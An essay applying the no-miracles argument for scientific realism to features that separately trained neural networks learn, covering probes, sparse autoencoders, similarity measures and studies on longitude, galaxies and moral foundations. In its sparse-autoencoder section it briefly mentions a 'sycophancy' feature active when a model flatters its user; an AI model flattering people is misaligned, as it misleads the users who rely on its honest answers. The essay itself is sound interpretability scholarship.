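# The No-Miracles Argument Applied to Concepts That Many Neural Networks Learn Independently

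## The no-miracles argument and the idea of a learned representation

The no-miracles argument is an argument for scientific realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful scientific theories are approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. It starts from successes such as astronomers predicting eclipses to the second and engineers using quantum mechanics to build lasers. Realists argue that these successes would be a miracle if the theories behind them were badly wrong, so the theories must be at least roughly right.

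A similar argument can be made about neural networks, the trained programs behind present-day AI. Networks that different organisations trained separately often represent their inputs in similar ways, and they perform well. The conclusion would be that these shared representations must correspond to something real. Whether that follows depends on exactly what is being inferred and on what researchers find when they look inside a network.

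### Realism and its opponents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides the realist's position into three commitments. The metaphysical one is that the world scientists investigate exists independently of anyone's mind. The semantic one is that claims about unobservable things are literally true or false, so "electrons carry negative charge" has a truth value just as "the kettle is on" does. The epistemological one is that scientists know many such claims to be true or nearly true. "Unobservable" here means beyond the unaided human senses, so a planet is observable but a proton is not.

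Idealists reject the metaphysical commitment, though few philosophers of science are idealists now. Instrumentalists traditionally reject the semantic one. They treat talk of electrons as a tool for predicting observable events, with no literal meaning. Bas van Fraassen, whose constructive empiricism dates from 1980, accepts that such talk has literal meaning but withholds belief in it. In his view, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning correct about everything observable, and accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate.

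J.J.C. Smart gave an early version of the no-miracles argument in 1963, and *Realism, Miracles, and the Common Cause* (1982) opens with it. Smart argued against the view that statements about electrons are useful only for predicting observations, such as the movement of the needle of a galvanometer, which measures electric current, or the visible tracks that charged particles leave in a cloud chamber. If there are no electrons, it is baffling that the needle and the tracks behave just as the theory requires. Smart wrote that anyone who denies that electrons exist "must believe in a cosmic coincidence". *The Paradox of Instrumentalism* quotes the continuation, in which Smart says that on a realist reading "a lot of surprising facts no longer seem surprising". Hilary Putnam's 1975 version gave the argument its name by claiming that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success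 of science a miracle".

### An inference to the best explanation

Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, treats the no-miracles argument as a special case of an ordinary kind of reasoning, inference to the best explanation. He borrows an example from van Fraassen in which someone hears scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, finds cheese missing, and infers that a mouse has moved in. Nobody has seen the mouse, but nothing else explains the noises and the missing cheese so well.

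What licenses that step is harder to say than one might expect. Merely having an explanation is too little: Martians who planted marine fossils on mountain tops to surprise us would explain why the fossils are there. And even the best explanation on offer may be false. Musgrave's repair is to weaken the conclusion and to state the principle openly as a premise:

1. It is reasonable to believe, tentatively, the best available explanation of any fact.
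2. *F* is a fact.
3. Hypothesis *H* explains *F*, and no available rival explains it as well.
4. So it is reasonable to believe *H*.

The conclusion now follows deductively, and the controversy is about premise 1. In the no-miracles argument, *F* is the fact that all of some theory's predictions about observable things come out true, and *H* is the hypothesis that the theory is true. A follower of van Fraassen may want to believe only that everything observable is *as if* the theory were true. Musgrave replies that this explains nothing, in the same way that "things are as if it were raining" only redescribes wet streets, whereas rain explains them. He concedes that this does not refute constructive empiricism, since a constructive empiricist can give up on explanation altogether.

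False theories can succeed too. In 1968, Smart imagined a sixteenth-century astronomer who believes Copernicus and regards Ptolemy's system of epicycles, with its stationary earth, as a mere calculating device. This astronomer can explain that the device works because it yields almost the same planetary motions as the true theory. Realism can therefore explain a false theory's success by its likeness to a true theory, even if the likeness is only partial.

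Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, doubts that scientists would accept this kind of explanation, because they reject explanations that neither yield new predictions nor unify facts that seemed unrelated. The classic example is explaining why opium causes sleep by its "dormitive virtue", and Frost-Arnold thinks that realism about science fails in the same way. The objection has some force against a thesis about science in general, but much less against a hypothesis about one feature of a network, which does yield new predictions, for instance about inputs nobody has tried yet.

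Putnam's wording shifts between two arguments. In 1975 he explained the success of science as a whole by saying, in a phrase that Frost-Arnold quotes, that "theories accepted in a mature science are typically approximately true". In 1978, as Bastianelli notes in *Putnam’s no Miracles Argument*, he wrote about a single theory, saying that if it were not true, it would be "a miracle that it was capable of generating successful predictions". The theory in a single-theory argument has usually been picked out because it succeeded, whereas an argument from science as a whole relies on the share of accepted theories that go on to predict well, and so has to count the failures too. Critics who recast the argument in terms of probability direct the charge of base-rate fallacy (ignoring how common true theories are to begin with) mainly at the single-theory version. Other critics attack both versions.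 Van Fraassen observes that science discards its unsuccessful theories, and Larry Laudan points out that many successful theories of the past proved false.

### Inside a trained network

An artificial neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters, which start out random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After many repetitions, the model predicts text well. No one specifies which intermediate quantities it should compute to make its predictions.

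The arithmetic runs through a stack of layers. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) explains that after each layer the model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token of the text, called the hidden state. In Meta's Llama-2 models, this vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. Such a pattern of internal activity is the network's *representation* of its input. A *feature* is a direction or component of the representation that varies with some recognisable property of inputs. The further a hidden state lies along a feature's direction, the more of that property the input has.

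Nothing on the face of a hidden state shows which directions matter. To find out whether it carries, say, the location of a city, researchers train a *probe*, a simple predictor that takes hidden states as its input. They put the hidden states for many place names into a matrix *A*, one row for each name, and the true coordinates into a matrix *Y*. Then they choose weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

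The first term penalises wrong coordinates. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. The researchers then score its predictions on names they had left out, usually by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than assigning every place the average, and a negative value is worse. A good score shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. Some of the structure may also come from the probe, since it was trained on the right answers.

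A *sparse autoencoder* requires no such answers. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild each hidden state *h* as a weighted sum of vectors from a large learned stock:

*h* ≈ *f*₁(*h*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*h*)*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* measures how strongly that direction is active, and *b* is a constant. There are more directions than entries in *h*, but training keeps almost all the *f* at zero for any given input, so each hidden state splits into a few simpler features. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The name can imply a concept that the model doesn't have. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "sycophancy" feature, which is active when a model flatters its user, though a model can flatter people without having any concept of flattery.

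Researchers use *steering* to test whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. They take the average hidden state over inputs that have a property, subtract the average over inputs that lack it, and scale the result to length one. Then they add a multiple of this vector *v* to the hidden state while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and check whether the output changes. Editing a single neuron can also change the output. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fixed the value of one neuron in a Llama-2 model that varies with the release dates of songs, films and books, which changed the decade the model predicted for a famous title.

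### A feature for longitude

The same study provides the simpler of two examples. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. On held-out places, R² was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. The longitude feature is the direction the probe finds for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark also found a longitude feature in the separately trained Pythia models, though it was less accurate, which they attribute to a much smaller training corpus. Others have since repeated the exercise. *More than Correlation* (2023) covers DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the error of nonlinear probes mostly falls towards a model's last layers.

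A feature *tracks* a property when it varies with the property because of it, and not through an accident of the data. If this feature kept turning up and yet tracked nothing, that would be close to a miracle, because it would have to place thousands of unseen towns roughly where they belong by accident, in one family of models after another.

It is less certain that the feature tracks *longitude*. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that record only which words tend to occur near which others. Averaging these vectors over the words of a place name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 0.79, about the level of a mid-sized Pythia model. Some of the signal comes from British spellings such as "learnt", which lie closer to the names of eastern places, and from "ucla"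 and "purdue", which lie closer to the names of western ones. Much of the score also comes from sorting places into countries. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models. Within countries, Llama-2 orders places from west to east only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23.

Gurnee and Tegmark had themselves considered that a network might represent only which country a place is in, and that the probe might then supply the map. When they withheld whole countries from the probe's training, its errors more than doubled in their largest model but stayed far below chance level, and the withheld countries tended to land in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average. The feature may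 thus differ from longitude somewhat as Ptolemy's system differs from Copernicus's, while giving nearly the same results over the range people have checked. Longitude is also a loop, so a faithful feature would put 179° east next to 179° west. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tests for this and finds signs of a circular representation in at least one model.

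Word associations and tracking need not be rival explanations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such structures to regularities in text. How often two months occur together, for example, depends only on the time between them. They also prove that the structure survives the removal of much of the direct evidence if a hidden variable governs which words occur together. For cities, that variable could well be location. Writers mention Lyon alongside Geneva because the two are close, and if position affects text in this way, the network learns longitude through word associations.

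### A feature for cruelty

The other example is a feature that tracks cruelty. Its nearest measured counterpart is a direction for Care, the concern with others' suffering that cruelty violates. Care is one of five concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment, along with Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for all five in 14 models from four families. These were seven models, each in a raw and an instruction-tuned version, so there were at most seven separate training runs. For each model, they took the average hidden state over scenarios about Care and subtracted the average over other scenarios. They checked the resulting direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, giving the model only the text. The directions separated the posts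 much as the human labels did, and steering along them shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways.

Here too, accident is a poor explanation of the recurrence, but a supposed cruelty feature might track many things other than cruelty. Liga and colleagues started from prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and asked whether the components that move the answer respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or only to the word "morally". They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a moral respect (comforting or mocking a crying child) or in a matter of prudence, manners, taste or evidence. In all 14 models, the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that move a moral verdict contributed nearly the same share to the non-moral verdicts. The features the researchers had located with sparse autoencoders responded mostly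 to the word "morally". The models can distinguish between these kinds of standard. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they favoured the annotators' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time, but that information contributed only a few per cent to the moral verdict. A supposed cruelty feature could therefore represent badness of any kind, or respond to particular words.

Even a feature that avoided both would raise a question that does not arise for longitude. Geographers can check the position of Lyon without consulting anyone's opinion, but the labels for cruelty come from people, and a network trained on human writing might simply reproduce what people call cruel. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Moral naturalists add that moral properties are natural ones, which a system could in principle learn from data. If cruelty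 consists, for instance, in causing suffering deliberately and with indifference or pleasure, a network could learn to detect it from enough descriptions of people hurting one another, much as it learns longitude. An opponent of moral realism can accept every one of these measurements and reply that the feature follows a practice, shared by the writers of the training text, of condemning certain acts. The naturalist still has to show that the property the feature follows is a moral one, because a network could accurately detect the deliberate infliction of suffering even if there were no fact about whether it is wrong.

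## How similar separately trained networks are, and how this is measured

Researchers found the longitude and Care directions in several families of language model, but they were looking for them. A no-miracles argument about networks needs broader evidence of *convergence*, meaning that separately trained networks come to represent the same inputs in similar ways, including ways that nobody thought to look for. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality, and that the trend strengthens as networks become larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as networks see only their training data.

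How well the evidence supports this depends heavily on the measure of similarity, and most of the dispute since 2024 has been about measurement.

### Comparing tables of similarities

Researchers cannot compare two networks' hidden states entry by entry. One network may use 4,096 numbers for each input and another 768. Even when the lengths match, the 17th entry in one does not correspond to the 17th entry in the other, because each network's parameters started from different random values.

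Researchers instead compare how the inputs relate to one another inside each network. They give both networks the same *n* inputs and record the vector each network produces for each input. Then, for each network separately, they compute the similarity of every pair of inputs, usually as the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries). This gives a table *K* for the first network and a table *L* for the second, where *K*ᵢⱼ and *L*ᵢⱼ are the similarities of inputs *i* and *j* in the respective networks. Both tables have *n* rows and *n* columns, whatever the size of the networks, so they can be compared entry by entry.

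A small invented example shows the procedure. Network A represents a city by two numbers and network B by three. In A, the inner product of Lyon with Geneva is 5×4 + 0×3 = 20. Lyon's product with Milan is 15, with Kyoto −15 and with Osaka −20, so its two nearest neighbours are Geneva and Milan. Doing the same for every city in both networks gives this table:

| City | Vector in A | Two nearest in A | Vector in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
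|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | (5, 0) | Geneva, Milan | (3, 0, 0) | Geneva, Milan | 2 of 2 |
| Geneva | (4, 3) | Milan, Lyon | (2, 2, 1) | Milan, Lyon | 2 of 2 |
| Milan | (3, 4) | Geneva, Lyon | (2, 1, 2) | Geneva, Lyon | 2 of 2 |
| Osaka | (−4, 3) | Kyoto, Milan | (−2, 1, 2) | Kyoto, Milan | 2 of 2 |
| Kyoto | (−3, 4) | Osaka, Milan | (−2, 2, 1) | Osaka, Geneva | 1 of 2 |

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the average of the shared fractions. If *N*_A(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in network A, and *N*_B(*i*) is the same for B, then

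overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

Here *n* is 5 and *k* is 2, and the overlap is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9.

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses every entry of the tables. First one centres each table, by subtracting from every entry the average of its row and the average of its column and adding back the average of the whole table. If *K̄* and *L̄* are the centred tables, then

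CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K̄*ᵢⱼ*L̄*ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *K̄*ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ *L̄*ᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 when one centred table is a scaled copy of the other, and close to 0 when high entries in one table do not go with high entries in the other. Rotating all of a network's vectors or doubling their length does not change it. For the five cities it is 0.98, higher than the overlap, because the split between Europe and Japan accounts for most of the variation in both tables and Kyoto's second neighbour has little effect. CKA is therefore a *global* measure, while neighbour overlap is a *local* one. Huh and colleagues relied on neighbour overlap after finding only a very weak trend with CKA. They suggest that the exact similarity between very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

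### Stitching two networks together

Similarity tables describe how a network arranges its inputs, but they don't show whether another network could make use of that arrangement. *Model stitching* tests this directly. Researchers take the first *k* layers of a network *f* and the later layers of a network *g*, and place a new layer *h* between them:

input → *f*₁ → … → *f*ₖ → *h* → *g*ₖ₊₁ → … → *g*ₘ → output

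They train only *h*, which is restricted to a simple linear translation, and freeze everything else. If the hybrid performs well, the two representations are compatible up to that translation. Huh and colleagues collect several successes. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet pictures to one trained on photographs of places, and the hybrid still performed well, though the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. Others connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map, and the combined model answered questions about pictures well.

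However, a stitch that works in one direction may fail in the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that this happens often, because one representation has lost information that the other still holds, so a fair test must stitch in both directions. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a good result at the output can hide differences in which inputs the two networks treat as equivalent.

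Some researchers both compare networks' neighbours and exchange layers between networks, because each method has blind spots. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action, building several versions on different frozen image models. The versions built on transformers, the design behind present-day language models, mostly shared more neighbours with a reference version as training went on, and several pairs could exchange layers through a small adapter with limited loss of planning ability. A version built on an older convolutional design remained dissimilar. The researchers attribute this to architecture, but that version was also the worst planner in four of the five environments. The Platonic hypothesis would also predict this result, since it concerns capable networks.

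### The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis

The first of Huh and colleagues' two main experiments compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with *k* = 10. They also scored each model on 19 other image-classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78. Models that solved more tasks had more neighbours in common with one another, while the representations of weak models varied more. However, the models were less varied than their number suggests, because 49 of them were small networks of one design, trained with one objective on different collections of images.

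The second part compares vision models with language models, which have no inputs in common. The researchers used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model, and treated each pair as one input in the similarity tables. Since nobody knows which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other, they computed the neighbour overlap for every pair of layers and kept the highest. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Language models that were closer to DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions or labels, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

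Huh and colleagues note that the overlap is low in absolute terms, reaching only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. For a typical image, this means that fewer than two of its ten nearest neighbours match those of its caption. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. The score may be low partly because a caption omits most of what is in a picture, and they found that more detailed captions raised it.

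### What chance alone produces

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked what such scores would be if the two networks had nothing in common. For unrelated networks, each of an input's *k* neighbours in A has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being among its *k* neighbours in B, so the expected neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1). With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, that is about 0.01, well below 0.16. For the five cities it is 2/4, or 0.5, so the score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks.

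CKA has a more serious problem, because its chance level is of order *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector (the network's *width*) and *n* is the number of inputs. When vectors have many more entries than there are inputs, random vectors lie almost at right angles to one another. In both networks, each input is then similar only to itself, so the two similarity tables look alike even though the networks share no information. Among the 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues re-examined, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8. Since larger models tend to be wider, CKA could rise with size even if the networks were not converging.

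Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates similarity scores further. The highest of many chance scores is higher than their average, and the gap can grow with the number of pairs searched, at most roughly as the square root of that number's logarithm. Deeper models have more pairs to search, so they score higher for that reason alone.

The remedy, which Gröger and colleagues call *null calibration*, works as follows. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image now goes with the wrong caption. Repeat the entire analysis on the shuffled pairs, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed. Then rescale the observed score *s*:

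calibrated score = (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

A perfect match still scores 1, and any similarity that chance commonly produces scores 0. The test is lenient in one respect, because it only checks whether the networks are more similar than unrelated ones would be. Even two untrained networks might pass it when they receive the same images.

After this correction, the global trend largely disappeared. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on how well one network's cloud of points can be rotated onto the other's, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby points showed no agreement after correction, which suggests that the networks share neighbours but not the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker *Aristotelian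 Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because identical geometry would imply identical neighbours but not the reverse. They also caution that there is no true scale of similarity to check a calibrated score against.

### Disputes over the correction

Neighbour overlap is local and depends on which inputs are close, while CKA is global and depends on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a new global measure that does not compare distances. It computes each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the set of *n* − 1 links that joins all the inputs with the least total length, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. Agreement on this measure remained after calibration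 and generally rose with capability. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, for both trees and neighbours. The paper concludes that the pattern of relations converges at every scale, while distances converge much less.

Shi, Han and colleagues replied to both groups in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of those that the vision and language trees shared, so the tree measure, which was supposed to be global, mostly repeats a local one.

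Their reply to Gröger and colleagues is that the correction may itself have removed the global trend. CKA's chance level differs from layer to layer, and is highest where the vectors vary in the most directions. Because each shuffle repeats the search for the highest score, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even when the best real match lies in other layers. If that level rises from smaller to larger models faster than the real score does, the corrected trend weakens or reverses, although nothing about the representations has changed. Shi and colleagues correlated CKA with model size along four families of language model:

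| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained after the correction in the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This is a fair but modest conclusion, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA series had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend.

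They also tested the effect of trimming extreme entries from the vectors, which Huh and colleagues had done before scaling the vectors to equal length. With trimming, both CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layers rise with the size of the BLOOMZ models, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. Without trimming, both fall with size, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. So even the neighbour trend, which had survived calibration, can depend on a seemingly minor technical choice.

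Shi and colleagues explain the disagreements by arranging the tests by strength in a lattice. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. The test at the top requires all distances to match. Below it are tests for matching distances up to a change of scale, which include CKA, then for the same ranking of all distances, and then for the same neighbours. Tests that compare spanning trees are also below the ranking, but on a separate branch from neighbours. Squaring every distance in a network would change CKA but not the rankings, neighbours or trees. The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from a test near the bottom, although the hypothesis asserts agreement at the top. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues that the linear representation hypothesis cannot be assessed until its proponents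 specify which differences between representations should be ignored.

### More inputs, finer distinctions

The set has only 1,024 captioned images, which affects what it means for two models to have the same neighbours. In a set this sparse, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may not be much like it, because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a dense set, where the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose and the language model's is a caption about the same car model in any pose. Both matches are reasonable, but the two models have different neighbours.

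To test this, Koepke and colleagues drew neighbours from a larger set, of up to 15 million captioned images, and kept *k* at 10. The overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. When *k* instead grew with the set, staying at 1 per cent of its size, the agreement between images and text was stable. The researchers infer that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

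Missing detail in the captions is only part of the reason. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes, agreement between language and vision models improved as captions grew longer but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by how similarly two networks rank all the distances. Among 55 language models, the stronger recent ones also did not continue the earlier rise in agreement with capability when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the rise continued in part on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

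Shi and colleagues accept that the overlap collapses on larger sets but attribute at least part of the fall to scale. With *k* fixed at ten, each input's nearest neighbours lie closer to it as the set grows, so the test becomes stricter. In their experiment, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, though the chance level fell faster. The overlap fell almost not at all between copies of a Pythia model that differed only in their random starting point, and it fell moderately between pairs of vision models. A smaller overlap on a larger set is thus compatible with unchanged agreement about coarse distinctions, which is close to what Koepke and colleagues themselves conclude.

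Language models agree with one another much more closely. Koepke and colleagues compared six of them on captions for images of the same class, and the models' rankings of the distances between captions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. The longitude feature and the supposed cruelty feature both come from language models, so the convergence behind them can be detailed as well as broad, although these models also learn from much the same text.

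### Galaxies as a test case

Neighbour overlap alone cannot show that shared structure corresponds to anything outside the networks. Testing this requires inputs that people know about independently. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used galaxies, because astronomers can reconcile data from different instruments into a single physical account. They gave galaxy images to models from eleven families, most of which had trained mainly on everyday pictures, and left the models' parameters unchanged. They then used linear probes to try to predict each galaxy's redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance), the mass of its stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass. The reference values came from a catalogue of 45,000 galaxies. Astronomers infer these values from brightness at many wavelengths rather than measuring them directly,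 but the values do not depend on the networks being tested.

Larger models generally gave better predictions. Within a family, the neighbour overlap between models of adjacent size rose with the accuracy of the probes, with rank correlations of about 0.7. CKA showed no such relationship, which favours the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis. The pattern held even when the researchers compared images with spectra processed by a separate network. Spectra record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength and have almost nothing in common with photographs except the galaxy. The researchers also took 21 pairs of models and deleted the directions that the probes had used. Both measures of similarity fell in every case, whereas deleting random directions had no such effect. This is fairly direct evidence that physical information is part of what the networks share.

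The DINOv3 family was an exception. Its smaller models were trained to imitate one large model, and the larger of them resembled that teacher more and the other families less. The researchers excluded DINOv3 from later tests because it followed a different pattern, so the correlations in those tests describe only the remaining families.

A later study by some of the same researchers tested whether representations that share neighbours also encode physical quantities in the same way. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) examined every layer of 36 models on pairs of observations of the same galaxies by different instruments. In all 139 comparisons, some layer showed more neighbour overlap than shuffled pairings would produce, even after they corrected for the search through layers. Redshift probes trained and tested on images from one survey had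 an average R² of 0.50. When they applied these probes to the same networks' representations of the other survey's images, R² was negative (worse than guessing the average) in all 31 comparisons, with a median of −1.43. Neighbour overlap was also not a good guide to which layer to use. In all eight comparisons, a layer chosen by how well it matched galaxies across surveys predicted physical properties less accurately than a layer chosen by its predictions.

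A single network produced both sets of vectors, so the failure cannot come from two networks using different coordinates. Matching neighbours determine which galaxies resemble which, but not the direction along which redshift increases. Similarly, two representations of cities might both place Lyon beside Geneva and Milan, but a probe that reads longitude correctly from one could still give the wrong answer on the other.

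## Whether moral representations converge as strongly as perceptual and spatial ones

The claim that networks converge on cruelty might mean that probes can detect cruelty in the hidden states of every model, that every model relates cruelty to other moral concepts in the same way (for instance, by placing it closer to neglect than to blasphemy), or that the models classify the same acts as wrong. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, two models that relate wrongs to one another identically may still give them different weights when a choice involves two of them. Similar gaps can occur outside morality too. One network's representations of the same galaxies in two surveys could share neighbours without encoding redshift in the same way.

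### Moral Foundations Theory

Most studies of moral representations take their labels from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. The theory treats five moral concerns as innate, each with its own kind of violation. Cruelty violates Care, fraud violates Fairness, treason violates Loyalty, defiance violates Authority, and defilement violates Sanctity. Later versions add Liberty, which oppression violates. The theory calls Care, Fairness and Liberty *individualising* because they protect individuals, and Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity *binding* because they hold groups together.

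Not all psychologists accept this. Defenders of dyadic morality hold that moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm to someone, which would make Sanctity a form of Care. Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that the relations among the foundations vary considerably across societies. So the theory supplies labels and a testable prediction about how the foundations relate, but it gives no agreed standard for checking a model's moral representations, as the coordinates of Lyon do for its spatial ones.

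### Reading the foundations off a model

For the scenarios behind their directions, Yu and colleagues used a language model to expand a published set to about 200 per foundation, and added as many about breaches of mere convention for comparison. Human experts reviewed the generated scenarios. Of the labelled Reddit posts, the researchers kept those that annotators had confidently assigned to one foundation. They compared how far these posts lay along the foundation's direction with how far a comparison group lay along it, using

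standardised distance = *W*₁/σ

Here *W*₁ is the average amount the scores of one group would have to shift to match the other group's distribution, and σ is the typical spread of scores within a group. A distance of 1 means the groups are about one standard deviation apart.

Seven of the 14 models were raw, meaning they had no instruction tuning (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). All 35 combinations of raw model and foundation showed significant separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71, but at these distances the groups still largely overlap. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate, yet in the median model a random post about authority outscored a random comparison post only 61 per cent of the time (a probability known as the AUC), where guessing would give 50. For Loyalty, the figure was 56 per cent. These figures are somewhat inflated because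 the researchers reported each distance at the layer where it was largest. In the raw version of the smaller Llama-3.1 model, the comparison posts outscored the moral ones at a third of the layers.

Probes score far higher on neater sentences than on Reddit text. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one probe for each of six moral foundations, including Liberty. Each probe's training data were 32 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe classified all 16 of its test sentences correctly at some layer, though with so few sentences its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 79 per cent. The contrast with Reddit suggests that the choice of test material affects the score at least as much as the choice of model.

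Word associations may also supply much of the signal, as they do for place names. Barenholtz checked this for pain, which is closely related to Care. In each of 25 language models, Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction that separated descriptions of painful events from matched controls, with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on held-out sentences. Averaged static word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences. The language models could also tell pain from intense pleasure, but the word vectors did much worse at this.

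Instruction tuning changed the moral directions differently across model families. In the smaller Llama-3.1 model, the distance for Care rose by 0.35, and in Mistral-7B the distance for Sanctity rose by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations became harder to separate, by 0.09 to 0.34. Developers' choices late in training can therefore make models less alike than they were after learning from raw text.

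The steering results were more uniform. Yu and colleagues gave the models a standard moral questionnaire while steering them at varying strengths. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted almost in proportion to the steering strength. This is good evidence that the directions influence what the models write. But it doesn't test whether the direction for Care in one model corresponds to the one in another, because they steered each model only with its own directions.

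### How the foundations relate to one another

Yu and colleagues also computed the distance between every pair of foundations in each model. Loyalty and Authority were close together in all 14 models, at distances of 0.06 to 0.27. Sanctity was far from the others in 12 of the 14. In 12 models, Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Most models thus group Fairness, Loyalty and Authority together, with Care and Sanctity separate on either side. The researchers attribute the middle cluster to training that rewards compliance, and do not treat it as evidence about human morality.

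This is the most direct evidence that relations among moral concepts match across models, and the models resemble one another more than they resemble the theory. But the evidence is limited, because five foundations yield only ten distances per model and the 14 models come from at most seven separate training runs.

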